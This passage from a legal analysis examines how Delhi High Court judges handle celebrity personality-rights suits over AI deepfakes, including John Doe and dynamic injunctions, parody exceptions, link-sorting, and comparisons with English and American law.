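Another problem is how to describe the unknown defendant. Mohanlal's lawyers defined John Doe as unknown persons "who are infringing Plaintiff's intellectual property rights". But the suit is supposed to decide who has infringed those rights, so a man who posts an AI cartoon of Mohanlal can't tell from the description whether Mohanlal has sued him.

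In 2003 the publisher Bloomsbury asked an English court for an injunction against unnamed people who were offering newspapers stolen copies of an unpublished Harry Potter novel. The judge allowed the suit but held that the description of the defendants must be certain enough to show both who falls within it and who does not. "Whoever offered this book to these newspapers" met the test. For a deepfake, "whoever uploaded the video at this link" would meet it too, and the plaintiff would need little more on the first day.

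### Whom the order binds, and from when

Arora's injunction forbade John Doe, along with the named companies, to exploit Shamani's name, image, voice or likeness "for any commercial and/or personal gain". "John Doe" may cover only the people who posted the listed clips, or also anyone who later does the same kind of thing. Her instructions about subscriber details and amended lists fit the narrower reading better, since they depend on there being a limited set of accounts that the platforms can look up. But she did not rule out the wider reading, which a plaintiff's lawyer would certainly prefer when writing a threatening letter.

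In principle an injunction takes effect when the judge makes it, but Indian contempt law punishes only wilful disobedience, and a person can hardly wilfully disobey an order they have never heard of. The rules on ex parte orders require a plaintiff to send the papers promptly to the other side, and Arora allowed ten days. That is generous for a named company, but a plaintiff cannot send papers to John Doe until a platform has disclosed who he is and the details have proved genuine.

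Even a careful outsider who read Arora's order online would struggle to work out what it covers. Her table cites numbered paragraphs and pages of Shamani's complaint rather than listing the links, and the court does not publish the complaint with its orders. An uploader whose clip was removed might guess the reason from a notice on the platform, but someone deciding whether to take down a similar clip has nothing to compare it with.

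In practice, an injunction against unknown people works mainly through the platforms. Its ban on John Doe's future conduct is much harder to enforce, though it may still frighten people who have done nothing unlawful.

### What English and American courts require

The UK Supreme Court considered orders against unknown people in November 2023, in *Wolverhampton City Council v London Gypsies and Travellers*. Dozens of English local authorities had obtained injunctions against "persons unknown" to stop people camping on land without permission. These included newcomers, people who could not be identified and had not yet done or threatened anything. Groups representing Travellers argued that a court cannot issue a final order against people who are not parties to the case.

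The judges held that it can, but they treated such an order as a new kind of injunction that in effect binds everyone, and attached conditions. The applicant must show a compelling need that other measures do not meet. It must take reasonable steps to advertise the application, so that people who may be affected, or organisations that speak for them, can oppose it. It must also research and present the arguments that the absent newcomers might have made. The order must be limited in area and time, and the judges thought it should lapse after a year at most unless the authority applied to renew it. Anyone affected must have a generous right to ask the court to change or cancel it.

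The judges were writing about land and said their guidance was not meant to settle other kinds of case, such as protests. Indian courts do not have to follow it. Still, most of the conditions would transfer easily to a deepfake suit. A plaintiff facing many anonymous sexual fakes could show compelling need. Advertising in advance makes less sense, because it would prompt people to download the clip before it was removed, but a platform could post a notice of the order at every dead link. The duty to argue the absent party's side would probably help most, because it would oblige Shamani's lawyer to tell the judge which clips might be parody, instead of leaving her to spot them.

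Delhi differs most in its time limits. An interim order there normally lasts until the next hearing, but judges often extend it from one hearing to the next. Shetty got his interim order on 28 November 2024, and judgment came 22 months later. The actor Amitabh Bachchan got his in November 2022, and his suit ended almost four years later.

American federal courts start from a stricter rule. Under Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction binds only the parties, their officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and others "in active concert or participation" with them, and only if they have actual notice of it. Judge Learned Hand explained the principle in 1930, writing that a court "cannot lawfully enjoin the world at large". An American plaintiff can sue John Does and try to unmask them through the platforms. But if a stranger who has had no contact with any of them makes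 a new deepfake with a different tool, the existing order does not apply and the plaintiff has to sue again.

Rule 65(d) also requires the judge to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail within the order, without referring the reader to the complaint. Arora's table would fail that requirement. The requirement seems modest for any court that wants strangers to obey its orders. But an order that prints links to sexual deepfakes also advertises them. Sealing the list of pornographic links and leaving the rest open would solve most of that problem.

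The American rule protects bystanders better, but the English one is more useful to a plaintiff whose opponents keep changing. New uploaders of AI imitations can appear every hour, so the case for something like the English order is fairly strong, though it depends on the safeguards. Delhi judges have often granted similarly broad orders without them.

### Bhatia's objection and the plaintiffs' answer

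On 3 September 2026, Justice Anup Jairam Bhambhani of the Delhi High Court appointed two lawyers as amici curiae, independent advisers to the court. Gautam Bhatia will advise in Janhvi Kapoor's suit and Rohan Alva in Vivek Oberoi's. The first-named defendant in Kapoor's suit, *Janhvi Kapoor versus Ashok Kumar/John Doe and Ors* (2026), is an unknown person. *Delhi High Court Appoints Amici Curiae In Personality Rights Suit* (Thapliyal, 2026) reports that the judge wanted to examine "over-broad" requests that stray into defamation or satire.

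According to Thapliyal's 8 October report, Bhatia argued that broad claims put free speech at risk and that satire, memes and fan work deserve protection. He objected mainly to combining a standalone personality rights claim with a broad John Doe order.

A John Doe order and a claim with no fixed elements make each other worse. On its own, a John Doe order is not so objectionable if something identifies whom it covers, as the missing cable licence did in 2002. But with such a claim, a description like Mohanlal's has no clear limits, and nobody can say who the defendants are. Bhatia had told Bhambhani on 28 September that the answer depends on the kind of claim. According to Srivastava, he said that a claimant's recognisability matters where the interest is commercial, whereas privacy, defamation and dignity apply to everyone. Once the plaintiff picks a kind of claim, the unknown defendants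 also become easier to define, for example as people selling goods with an actor's face or people posting sexual fakes of her.

The plaintiffs' best answer is practical, and Oberoi's lawyers had already given it to the court in February. BananaIP's *AI, Identity & Injunctions* reports their argument that the misuse was on a large scale, that AI tools made it convincing, and that Oberoi could not identify every infringer. Their legal basis was common law, copyright principles and the constitutional right to privacy. The judge accepted that relief against unidentified people was necessary to prevent continuing and future violations.

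The difficulty of finding wrongdoers is a good argument for letting someone sue before they know whom they are suing, and for ordering platforms to remove particular clips and reveal who posted them. A person who finds two hundred fakes of themselves should not have to find two hundred names first. It is a weaker argument for a general ban that binds everyone unknown, because it doesn't help decide which uses are wrong. Bhatia's point survives the practical reply, I think mainly for that reason, though Bhambhani has yet to rule on it.

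### How these suits end

Many of the orders are never contested. On 5 February 2026, the judge heard only Oberoi's side. The order barred the defendants from using any identifiable aspect of his persona "in any manner", with or without AI, and from making or spreading content that tarnished his image. It also required platforms to remove a list of links and disclose identifying details. Kumar noted that nobody appears for Oberoi any longer, but the order remains in force.

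Normally a court can dismiss a suit that the plaintiff has stopped pursuing, which also ends any interim injunction. Bhambhani has instead kept Oberoi's case among his test suits. He said in court that his approach is to take a shapeless block of clay or wood and chip away what is not a personality right. This makes good use of a neglected case, but it leaves the unknown defendants under a sweeping order that Oberoi no longer seems to be defending.

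Someone caught by an order like this can challenge it under Order XXXIX, Rule 4 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which lets any dissatisfied party ask the judge to discharge or vary an injunction. If the plaintiff won it ex parte by knowingly making a false or misleading statement on an important point, the judge must normally cancel it. Someone who is not yet a party must first become one, either by coming forward as one of the John Does or by asking the court to add them under Order I, Rule 10.

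For most people this is not worthwhile. A college student with a meme page would have to hire a lawyer in Delhi, who would probably cost more than the page has ever earned. She would also have to give her name to the celebrity who is suing, though she may have felt able to make the joke only because she was anonymous. Arora's order in the Shamani suit does not invite affected strangers to object, whereas the English judges insisted on a generous invitation. Named defendants are in a much better position. At the first hearing in Mohanlal's suit, a merchandise site told the judge that it had already removed the listed items after a letter from Mohanlal, and asked to be dropped from the case.

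Most of the suits that finish end without a trial. Shetty's lawyer told Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav that his clients no longer wanted damages or costs and asked him to dispose of the case. Ashok Kumar was still listed as defendant 13 on the day of judgment. Later that month, Kaurav also ruled for the actor Arjun Kapoor. Thapliyal (2026), in *Delhi High Court Decrees Arjun Kapoor's Personality Rights Suit*, reports that the suit concerned the commercial exploitation of Kapoor's name and image, and that Kaurav ordered the infringing links removed.

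Amitabh Bachchan's decree of 5 November 2026 goes further in dealing with unknown defendants. On 9 October the court had told him that if he could not settle with every defendant and wanted to continue the case, he would have to appear in person. Jha reports in *Delhi High Court passes permanent injunction in Amitabh Bachchan's personality rights suit* that four defendants then settled: the developer of an "Amitabh Bachchan Video Call" app, the publisher of a quiz book with his photograph on it, a poster seller, and the man who had registered amitabhbachchan.in. They promised, on behalf of themselves, their heirs and their business successors, not to use his name, image or voice without permission. Four others had received summonses and never responded, so Kaurav ruled against them.

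He then extended the permanent injunction to unidentified infringers because Bachchan's complaint disclosed a continuing pattern of anonymous misuse through websites, apps, posters and messaging services. This went further than the order against the four silent defendants, who had at least had the chance to answer, whereas nobody had ever served John Doe. He relied on the plaintiff's untested account of past misuse to permanently bind people who may not yet have infringed when the plaintiff wrote it.

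Someone later accused under the decree would have 30 days from learning of it to try to have it set aside on the ground that they never received a summons. Indian procedure leaves open whether a person who started selling posters in 2027 counts as a defendant in a suit filed in 2022, a question Rule 65(d) would settle immediately.

Kaurav also allowed Bachchan to start new proceedings over any fresh cause of action. If the injunction already binds every future infringer, Bachchan could go straight to contempt and would seldom need a new suit. If he does need one, the John Doe clause adds little except against people whose misuse had already begun.

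## Proving the case and sorting the links

To get an interim order against unknown defendants before trial, a plaintiff in India must pass every part of the three-part test that Anil Kapoor met in 2023. Justice Subramonium Prasad restated the test on 1 July 2026 in the Delhi High Court's *Raghav Chadha versus Ashok Kumar John Doe and Ors* (2026), a politician's suit over AI videos. The plaintiff must show a prima facie case, meaning one that looks sound at first sight; a balance of convenience in their favour, meaning that they stand to lose more than the defendants; and harm that money cannot repair.

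A sexual deepfake easily meets the test for an interim injunction. The woman in it never agreed to it, the uploader has no good reason to keep it online until trial, and damages will not make viewers forget it. The case for an order against a mug with an actor's face is less clear. The seller may be breaking the law, but the actor mainly loses a licence fee, which a judge can calculate after trial, while an order might wipe out a small seller's festival sales. For a satirical clip, the balance of convenience matters most. A joke about this week's news has little value by the time a court gives judgment two years later, so the interim order in effect decides the case.

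When only the plaintiff's lawyers speak, nobody argues the defendants' side of that balance. To compensate, Order XXXIX, Rule 3 of the Code of Civil Procedure requires a judge who grants an injunction without notice to record why the delay of giving notice would defeat its purpose. But judges in these suits often apply the whole test in a single sentence whose wording hardly changes from case to case. In August 2026, Justice Bhambhani of the Delhi High Court refused to order the immediate removal of more than 90% of the links Janhvi Kapoor had listed, yet he still used the stock phrase that she would suffer irreparable loss unless he granted the injunction "as prayed-for".

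### What the plaintiff files

The main document is a list of links attached to the complaint. A useful list pairs each link with the person who posted it and the company that can take it down. The plaintiff adds screenshots, because posts change and disappear. The plaintiff also adds an affidavit, a sworn statement that the facts are true.

Indian evidence law also requires a certificate with electronic records. Under section 63(4)(c) of the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, 2023, the person in charge of the device that produced the record and an expert must both sign the certificate. The standard form includes a hash value, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters it.

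In the August suits, the judges granted relief before they had this certificate. The Delhi High Court gave Alakh Pandey four weeks to file his and granted his injunction the next day. Janhvi Kapoor got two weeks in the same order that directed the removal of her first batch of links. Her sister Khushi asked to be excused from filing one, and Justice Jyoti Singh postponed that request to 18 December, four months after ordering the links removed.

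This is probably harmless while a post is live, since the judge or the platform can look at it. Once the post is gone, the certificate is some of the best remaining proof of what it contained, so a poster who wants to contest the order needs it more than the plaintiff does.

The certificate also doesn't show that the picture on a page is fake, only that the screenshot is a true copy of the page. This limit matters more with AI. The August orders mention no expert evidence that an image came from an AI tool, so the judges relied on the plaintiff's word. That is usually enough for a sexual image, because publishing a real one without consent would be at least as bad. It is a weak basis when the case concerns a recording of a politician, who has a strong motive to call a real tape a deepfake. A judge could at least ask for the original footage or a sworn denial of the specific words.

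### The Balkrishna order

Acharya Balkrishna is managing director of Patanjali, a company that sells herbal medicines and household goods. The Supreme Court had made orders against him and the company over misleading health claims, which drew mockery online. He asked the Delhi High Court to remove memes, caricatures and news reports. On 23 March 2026 Justice Gedela told his lawyer that a public figure should "please be ready for brickbats too".

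The written order came the next day. According to *A Course Correction That Wasn't*, by the law student Shubham Thakare, it barred all the defendants from creating or sharing any content about Balkrishna on social media, websites, the metaverse, blockchain and "any Artificial Intelligence program". Gedela also ordered the listed memes taken down and told Meta to identify the people behind the accounts.

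Gedela's reasoning takes up five paragraphs. He described Balkrishna's standing, including his social media following and Himalayan expeditions, and found that Balkrishna met all three parts of the test. He cited no precedent for granting the injunction. Meta's lawyer had argued that the posts looked like "pure parody or at best lampooning", Google's had called the requests "very dangerous", and both had relied on the court's own leading case on parody. Gedela addressed these arguments in one sentence, finding that certain links appeared derogatory, defamatory, disparaging and in breach of Balkrishna's personality rights.

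Thakare is an outspoken critic of these orders, but this criticism seems fair. Disparagement is not a reason to find a publicity claim, and it falls well short of what a defamation claim needs before trial. Gedela also did not ask what the people who made or enjoyed the memes would lose. Balkrishna had sued only the platforms, and the court had to tell him to add the makers.

Thakare contrasts two orders from the Madras High Court. In T. Rangaraj's case, the judge declined to stop news reports and public discussion of a controversy about him. In the actor Kamal Haasan's case, the judge restrained unauthorised merchandise with morphed images but expressly permitted satire. Balkrishna's suit has since reached Justice Bhambhani, who will take it up only after his three test cases, Srivastava reported on 28 September.

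A month after Gedela's order, Singh handled the same objection a little more carefully. In the Delhi High Court's *Bhuvan Bam & Anr. versus Inkwynk & Ors* (2026), the comedian Bhuvan Bam, known for the YouTube series *BB Ki Vines*, complained of deepfakes and unlicensed merchandise. The platforms' lawyers said that some of the links were parody or caricature. Singh postponed that question to the next hearing but ordered 16 links taken down in the meantime, including links to YouTube Shorts, Spotify pages, a mug and a T-shirt. She did not record which links the platforms had objected to, so it is unclear whether any of the 16 were disputed.

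Judges had been drawing such distinctions for some time. Storyboard18's *Karan Johar approaches Delhi HC to protect his personality rights* reports that in September 2025 Justice Arora told Johar's lawyers that memes are not necessarily disparaging and that she could not order every fan page blocked. Two months later she sent Raj Shamani's parody complaints to a separate suit. In 2025 a judge who cared about parody had to find it in the plaintiff's list herself, but in August 2026 Bhambhani began making plaintiffs sort their lists before he would rule.

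### Three lists in nine days

Pandey's lawyers came back with their table on 5 August. The Delhi High Court's *Alakh Pandey versus John Doe(s) and Ors* (2026) reproduces it, with 56 links in three groups:

- **Vulgar or obscene:** 43 links, made up of 32 stickers, eight GIFs on Google's site Tenor and three social media posts
- **Commercial:** ten links, mostly to sites and channels offering discount codes for his company's courses
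- **Impersonating:** an account each on Telegram, LinkedIn and X

Mistakes are easy to spot when the links are set out like this. The table lists seven of the Tenor GIFs against Google and another defendant, but the eighth against the defendant responsible for the stickers. The web addresses suggest that the vulgar group also includes a GIF about Women's Day and one telling students to study. An address does not show what is in a picture, and Bhambhani may well have looked at the GIFs themselves. But Pandey's lawyers wrote the labels, and the other side had not yet replied.

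Bhambhani wrote that the claim as pleaded might be too broad. He would not let personality rights suppress information about wrongdoing, or eliminate caricature, lampooning and parody as a genre. He then limited Pandey's protection to the three groups in the table. But in the operative paragraph he granted the injunction in the words Pandey's lawyers had drafted, which forbid twelve defendants to use his name, image or voice "in any manner whatsoever" that violates his personality rights. Bhambhani explained that he had done so because the listed links fell into the three groups, so the narrower reading is the sensible one. A sticker maker who read only the operative paragraph could easily conclude that it banned every use of Pandey's face.

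Six days later he considered Janhvi Kapoor's list of 6,884 links. He called her requests "over-broad", partly because of that number, and refused a blanket order. Links 1 to 552, 8% of the total, appeared to him grossly vulgar or pornographic on their face, and she had evidently not permitted them. He told the two government bodies to have those links removed within three weeks.

The lawyers had to sort every link on the list into three groups: pornographic material, material that directly makes money from her, and material that indirectly promotes goods and services using her name or likeness. The judge put off ruling on the last two. Kumar welcomes the split between those two because both raise a publicity question, but promotion also raises the question of whether buyers are misled, and each question needs its own evidence.

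However, the groups seem to include an impersonator only if the account is pornographic or earns money from Kapoor, though Bhambhani had accepted impersonation as a category for Pandey. Bar and Bench reported that Kapoor had also complained of impersonating accounts, fake booking agencies and chatbots. At the hearing, Bhambhani was also sceptical about the commercial groups, asking why a photographer should not sell a photograph and who owns the rights if a potter paints a celebrity on a mug.

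Her lawyers had finished sorting the links by 3 September, according to a later Delhi High Court order. Bhambhani could not hear them because the Supreme Court had told him to hear another batch of cases daily. He then made the suit one of his test cases, which left the other 6,332 links undecided until a ruling on the law.

The same lawyers acted for Khushi Kapoor, whose suit was before Singh. Kumar records that on 11 August, the day of Janhvi's hearing, they asked for Khushi's case to be called later and then missed the second call. The next morning they pursued only 170 links, and Kumar guesses that they had learned to limit the number.

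The Delhi High Court attached the list to its order, with a label on each group:

| Group | Links | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stock photographs offered for licensing | 91 | 54% |
| Posters for sale | 61 | 36% |
| Pornographic or obscene pages | 10 | 6% |
| SeaArt pages with AI-made images or models | 6 | 4% |
| JanitorAI chatbot pages | 2 | 1% |

Of the 170 links, 152 (89%) led to ordinary photographs on sale. Judging by its web address, the first poster on the list shows Khushi's mother and sister with a fashion designer, not Khushi herself. Singh held that the stock-photo company had also violated copyright, though copyright in a press photograph normally belongs to the photographer or the agency. Srivastava (2026) found in *Delhi HC orders takedown of derogatory content on actress Khushi Kapoor* that the company's pages were still online five days after the order.

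Singh had looked at the screenshots, but her finding on the three-part test is again one short paragraph. Her general ban was much wider than the list of removals. It covered any exploitation of Khushi Kapoor's identity for commercial or personal gain "and/or otherwise", with no exception for parody or news. Khushi and her sister sued in the same court in the same week, with the same lawyers, but Khushi got a short list and a sweeping ban, while her sister got a longer list and no general ban. The ban matters more than the list to an unknown person deciding what they may post.

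### The singing dolls

Almost every judge and lawyer who raises parody in these suits cites *D.M. Entertainment v. Baby Gift House*, a 2010 Delhi High Court decision. The Punjabi pop star Daler Mehndi's company sued shops selling dolls that looked like him and sang parts of his songs. It won because the sellers were making money from his persona without a licence.

In paragraph 14, however, the judge wrote that too much emphasis on a famous person's publicity rights could chill free speech, so caricature, lampooning and parody may not infringe them. He had in mind newspaper cartoons, mime, theatre, films and songs, and he did not regard these as commercial exploitation in themselves, even though newspapers and theatres charge for them. Meta and Google cited this case against Balkrishna, and Bhambhani relied on it in Pandey's suit.

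The exception is helpful but loosely worded. The word "may" leaves a judge free to find that a particular parody does infringe, and the judgment gives no test for what counts as a parody. Courts have sometimes overlooked the exception. Thakare points out that in an early order in Rajat Sharma's suit, the Delhi court restrained "Baap ki Adalat", a play on the title of his television show *Aap Ki Adalat*. The new title changes "your court" to roughly "daddy's court", which is an obvious parody.

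Bhatia, the adviser in Janhvi Kapoor's case, would go further than the 2010 judgment and protect memes and fan work. Much fan work isn't humorous, so fans would have to argue instead that they were not exploiting anybody.

### Fifty-two documents about a politician

Raghav Chadha represents Punjab in the upper house of India's parliament. In April 2026 he and several colleagues left the Aam Aadmi Party for the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party, and he says unknown people then began a campaign of "hyper-realistic" deepfakes against him. His lawyers sought a ban on imitating his face, voice, cadence and "highly refined vocabulary" for any commercial, political or malicious purpose.

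Prasad doubted that the suit concerned personality rights at all. He thought such a claim required someone's identity to be used in a way that confuses people and suggests an endorsement. When he asked whether Chadha's senior lawyer would press the claim, the lawyer dropped it and relied on defamation alone.

This meant he had to meet a stricter test. In the English case *Bonnard v. Perryman* (1891), the court held that a judge should not normally stop an alleged libel before trial if the publisher intends to prove it true, because nobody has suffered a legal wrong until the statement is shown to be false. The Indian Supreme Court applied this principle in *Bloomberg v. Zee*, the source of the "malicious or palpably false" test, and added that the defence must be one that would undoubtedly fail at trial. The plaintiff therefore needs much more than a case that looks sound at first sight.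 Prasad added that a public figure must meet an even higher standard, quoting a line from 1862 that people in public positions must not be "too thin skinned".

Prasad then went through the 52 documents. Most were satire about Chadha's political decisions, and he left them up because jokes about changing parties are part of politics. He identified six by number as profane, vulgar and beyond harmless satire. He gave two platforms two weeks to remove those six and hand over the accounts' subscriber details, and he barred the unknown defendants from posting them elsewhere.

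This is the most careful sorting in any of these orders, but it was slow. The court had confined the argument to those 52 documents on 21 May, almost six weeks before Prasad ruled, and most viral clips have stopped spreading by then.

The judge's dividing line is also slightly odd for a defamation case. He found malice in some of the documents, but said he removed the six because they were obscene, not because they were false. He did not say which of the 52 were realistic, or whether any viewer had mistaken one for genuine footage. A polite and convincing fake of Chadha confessing to a bribe would hurt him far more than a crude one, but the obscenity ground would not cover it. The "palpably false" test should, provided that Chadha swears he never said the words and nobody produces a recording of him saying them.

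### When the viewer believes the fake

The plaintiffs have a good reply to the parody exception, which is that a realistic fake is no parody to a viewer who believes it. The form of a newspaper cartoon, like that of every example in the 2010 judgment, shows the audience that somebody is performing or exaggerating. A face-swapped video has no such form, and a caption saying "parody" is lost as soon as someone downloads the clip and forwards it, so a video posted as a joke can become a fraud as it circulates.

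This reply defeats any rule that excuses a fake because its maker was joking. It doesn't show that every realistic fake is unlawful, since someone will believe almost any fake. A fairer test is whether an ordinary viewer would take the clip for real when seeing it at that link, with its caption and account name. Because the orders work link by link, a judge can reach different answers for the labelled original and an unlabelled copy.

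Plaintiffs should also be able to prove deception if it is happening. Worried messages to an actor's office, comments from people who believed a clip, or a police complaint from someone who lost money would help. The closest the August orders come to such evidence is Khushi Kapoor's weak argument from the number of followers of a page in her name. Bhambhani's impersonation category in Pandey's case is probably the best available answer to the plaintiffs' reply. It covers fakes that pass for the real person but not those that plainly make fun of him.

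### A sorting table

Together, the orders give a judge or a platform's review team most of what they would need to sort a list of links. The first three rows below follow Bhambhani's categories for Pandey, and the fourth follows *Bloomberg v. Zee*. The last two draw on the 2010 judgment and on the exemptions Justice Kaurav wrote into Kriti Sanon's order in October. The proof column is partly a suggestion, because the judges seldom named the proof they relied on.

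| Kind of link | Question to ask | Proof to file | Before trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Does it show an identifiable person sexually, without consent? | Sealed screenshot; sworn denial of consent | Remove at once |
| Commercial | Does the poster earn money from the identity without any right to? | The offer, price or advert | Remove plain cases; hear photographers and fan sellers first |
| Impersonating | Would an ordinary viewer think this is the person, or their account? | Profile page; signs that people were misled | Remove, or order a clear label |
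| Defamatory | Is it malicious or palpably false, with no real defence? | Sworn denial of the specific claim; original footage | Leave up unless the answer is clearly yes |
| Parody | Is the joke apparent at this link? | The whole clip, with its caption | Leave up |
| News | Does it report or comment on real events? | The whole article or programme | Leave up |

Many links fit more than one row, so the order of the questions matters. The sorter should ask about sexual content first, because neither parody nor news reporting justifies a fake sex video of a real woman. Parody and news should come next, before commercial use, so that a satirist's video isn't classed as commercial just because the channel carries advertising. The investment advert with a cloned voice falls under both commercial use and impersonation, and either is enough to remove it.

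Some links are hard to sort. A plaintiff's team searching for a deepfake will also find any fact-checker's article that shows the clip to expose it. The article belongs in the news row, but someone has to read it to know that. Chatbot pages are harder. People who talk to a Khushi Kapoor character on JanitorAI presumably know that it is not her, so impersonation fits badly, and anything obscene appears in the chats and may not be on the page the judge sees.

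Someone then has to check the links. Meta's lawyer exaggerated in telling Bhambhani that it was not humanly possible to check the 5,000 or so in Janhvi Kapoor's suit. At a minute each, her 6,884 links would take one person about 115 hours, or three working weeks, and her own team had presumably opened them all to compile the list. But a judge with a full day's cases could not check them all. Checking even the 552 links that Bhambhani ordered removed would have taken more than nine hours.

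The plaintiff therefore has to sort the links first, and the judge needs a quick way to check the sorting. A court officer could open 60 of the 552 links at random, which would take about an hour. If all 60 were correctly labelled, the judge could be about 95% confident that no more than 5% of the whole batch were wrong. If the sample included a Women's Day greeting labelled as pornography, the judge could send the whole list back.

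## Extending an order to new links

A list of links becomes incomplete as soon as someone uploads the same clip at another address. Delhi judges first faced this problem in film piracy cases, and they reuse the solution from those cases in their orders on faces and voices, sometimes word for word.

### How the piracy orders grew

In *UTV Software v. 1337x.to* (2019), several film companies sued websites that offered the companies' films for free. The sites' operators never came to court. Whenever internet providers blocked a site, its operator could open a mirror site, a copy at a nearly identical address, perhaps with one digit added.

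Justice Manmohan held that a court may block a whole website, even one with some lawful content, if it is a "rogue website", and he listed the signs of one. Its main purpose is to infringe copyright or help others do so, and it does this flagrantly. Its owner masks the registration details and ignores takedown notices. Courts in other countries may already have blocked it, or it may teach visitors how to get round a block. Manmohan looked at the character of a site instead of counting its files, because a pirate could otherwise avoid a block by adding a few lawful films.

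The judge then turned to the mirror sites. Indian law had no procedure for them, so he adapted one from Singapore under the court's inherent powers. The film company applies to add the new address to the suit, with an affidavit and evidence that it leads to a site the court has already ruled against. The joint registrar checks the evidence and, if satisfied, tells internet providers to block the address. Anyone aggrieved can appeal to a judge. The registrar only has to compare two websites, because the judge has already decided the harder question of whether to block the original site in a final judgment.

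In *Universal City Studios v. Dotmovies.baby*, heard by Justice Prathiba M. Singh in August 2023, Hollywood studios also asked for protection for films and series they had not yet made. Singh reasoned that copyright exists as soon as someone creates a work, that pirates upload new titles almost at once, and that a studio cannot go back to court for every release. She let the studios extend the order to new sites and new works by filing an application with an affidavit and evidence, and called this a dynamic+ injunction. Her check was lighter than Manmohan's, because the order took effect against a new site once the studio had filed its papers. Anyone who disputed a film's ownership could come to court.

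Singh decided Anil Kapoor's application six weeks after she created the dynamic+ injunction for films. However, she let his order extend to unlisted links only if they were pornographic.

### Sadhguru and Warikoo

Another Delhi judge made the full transfer in May 2025. Jagadish Vasudev, the spiritual teacher known as Sadhguru, complained of AI-made videos in which he seemed to endorse an investment platform and a hair product. Fake news sites had also falsely reported his arrest to draw people into the investment scheme. In *Sadhguru Jagadish Vasudev v. Igor Isakov* (2025), Justice Saurabh Banerjee of the Delhi High Court granted him a dynamic+ injunction on 30 May, at the first hearing.

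Banerjee relied on *Dotmovies* and on a Bombay case about web-series extracts posted on several platforms, both of which concerned copies of existing works. He also used piracy vocabulary throughout, even referring to "unauthorized streaming of the plaintiff's personality rights", which makes little sense. He called the first 41 defendants "rogue websites", although 37 of them were behind YouTube channels, and he did not apply Manmohan's test to them one by one.

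His order reached new material by three routes:

- **By affidavit:** Sadhguru could swear to further websites, posts or accounts, and the domain registrar, X, Meta or Google then had to disable them and disclose who was behind them.
- **By request:** If he found more "false, fabricated and/ or deep fake content" on YouTube, he could ask Google to remove it within 36 hours. If Google raised "any doubt", he could go to the judge.
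- **Through the government:** The two government bodies had to have service providers block whatever other sites or accounts he later notified as infringing.

The third route favors the plaintiff most. The clause requires no affidavit and gives the government no power to question his view, even though it can lead to the blocking of an entire website.

Four days earlier, Justice Amit Bansal had used almost the same request clause in the Delhi High Court's *Ankur Warikoo v. John Doe* (2025). Warikoo teaches personal finance to about 15 million followers. Deepfakes showed him inviting viewers to WhatsApp groups for stock tips, where fraudsters took their money. Bansal did not use the word "dynamic" or cite any piracy case. His ban was also narrower, covering use of Warikoo's identity for "illegal commercial and/ or personal gain", whereas Banerjee's covered use "in any manner whatsoever". WIPO,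 the United Nations agency for intellectual property, summarised the Sadhguru order for its 2025 judges' forum as a ban on exploitation for commercial gain, so a foreign judge who read only the summary would think the order narrower than it is.

Bansal's order also required Meta to disclose the details of anyone behind a deepfake that Warikoo might find in the future, so an uploader could lose their anonymity over a video that no judge had seen.

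Warikoo had good reason to want a faster route. He told the court that the same fake video had appeared at three Instagram links. He complained to the police and then to Meta in December 2024. One copy, posted on 22 November, was still up on 4 May 2025 and had almost 66,000 views. Meta eventually removed only two of the three copies. A government appeals committee called his appeal premature and sent him back to Meta. Meanwhile, people were writing to him to say they had lost money.

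*Dynamic Injunctions Meet Personality Rights* (2025), by the Indian law firm Khurana and Khurana, praises the Sadhguru order but warns that a plaintiff can now have future content blocked with little continuing oversight from the court. It also objects that Banerjee did not consider parody or distinguish commercial exploitation from commentary. Both criticisms seem right. The firm overstates the order's effect when it says platforms become proactive gatekeepers, since they have to act only once the plaintiff reports something.

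### One new link, hour by hour

The Delhi High Court set out the procedure most clearly in *Sudhir Chaudhary v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025). Chaudhary, a Hindi television news anchor, sued over AI videos in which he seemed to give opinions on sensitive political subjects. On 10 October 2025 Justice Arora gave him a way to deal with later videos. Suppose his staff find a new one on YouTube at nine on a Monday morning.

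At 9 a.m. on Monday, the staff decide whether the video falls under the order, which covers anything "identical or content similar" to the suit's subject matter. At this point, only the plaintiff's side judges whether the video is unlawful.

On Monday at 10 a.m., they send Google the link and ask for its removal. Arora did not require an affidavit for this request, so nobody has to swear that the video is fake.

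If Google has doubts, it must tell Chaudhary by 10 a.m. on Tuesday. A reviewer at Google now makes the decision and can see the video, its caption and the channel, but cannot know whether Chaudhary ever spoke the words. The order does not require Google to ask the uploader.

**By Wednesday, 10 a.m.** If Google has raised no doubt, it must have removed the video. No court officer has looked at it.

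If Google objects, Chaudhary can apply to the judge. The order does not require Google to remove the video in the meantime, and it sets no deadline for the judge. The next hearing was more than five months away, though Chaudhary could ask for an earlier one.

An uploader whose account is not "primarily" rogue can ask the court to change the order after the removal, but must first undertake not to infringe Chaudhary's rights. That works well for a general news channel that lost its account because of one bad clip. It is awkward for a satirist who thinks her clip was lawful, because even if she could sign in good faith, she would be making a promise to a man she says she never wronged. The Bansal and Banerjee orders have no such clause, so uploaders have to rely on the ordinary rules for challenging an injunction.

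Proceedings under those rules are slow. In Vivek Oberoi's suit, one defendant asked the Delhi High Court to cancel its interim order of 5 February 2026. The court issued notice of the request on 6 July and gave Oberoi time to reply. The matter was still before Justice Bhambhani on 28 July.

The platform is therefore the only real check during the first two days, and its incentives favour removal. It risks contempt proceedings and perhaps its safe harbour if it wrongly keeps a video up, but loses only the video if it wrongly takes one down. Google and Meta have objected vigorously to some lists in open court, but a lawyer arguing over 50 links has more time for each than a reviewer with a queue of requests.

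The paperwork can also be incomplete when a judge adds the links. Chaudhary's lawyer brought a second list of videos to the October hearing, and Arora added them to her order that day. She wrote that Chaudhary had affirmed on oath that the videos on both lists were fake, but in the same order she gave him until 20 October to file the affidavit for the second list.

### Matching a film and judging a face

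The piracy procedure works because someone can check a copied film against a fixed original. Fingerprinting software reduces a film's picture and sound to a compact code and compares it with the code of an uploaded file. A good system still finds a match if the uploader cropped the picture or lowered its quality. Documents can mostly settle the remaining questions, such as who owns the film and whether the site has a licence. Some cases are harder, such as a critic's review that includes a scene, but Manmohan largely avoided them by condemning only sites whose main business was piracy.

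This also explains why it was fairly safe to protect films that did not yet exist. Once Universal releases a film, copies can be matched against the original, and nobody needs to reconsider whether a pirate site may show it.

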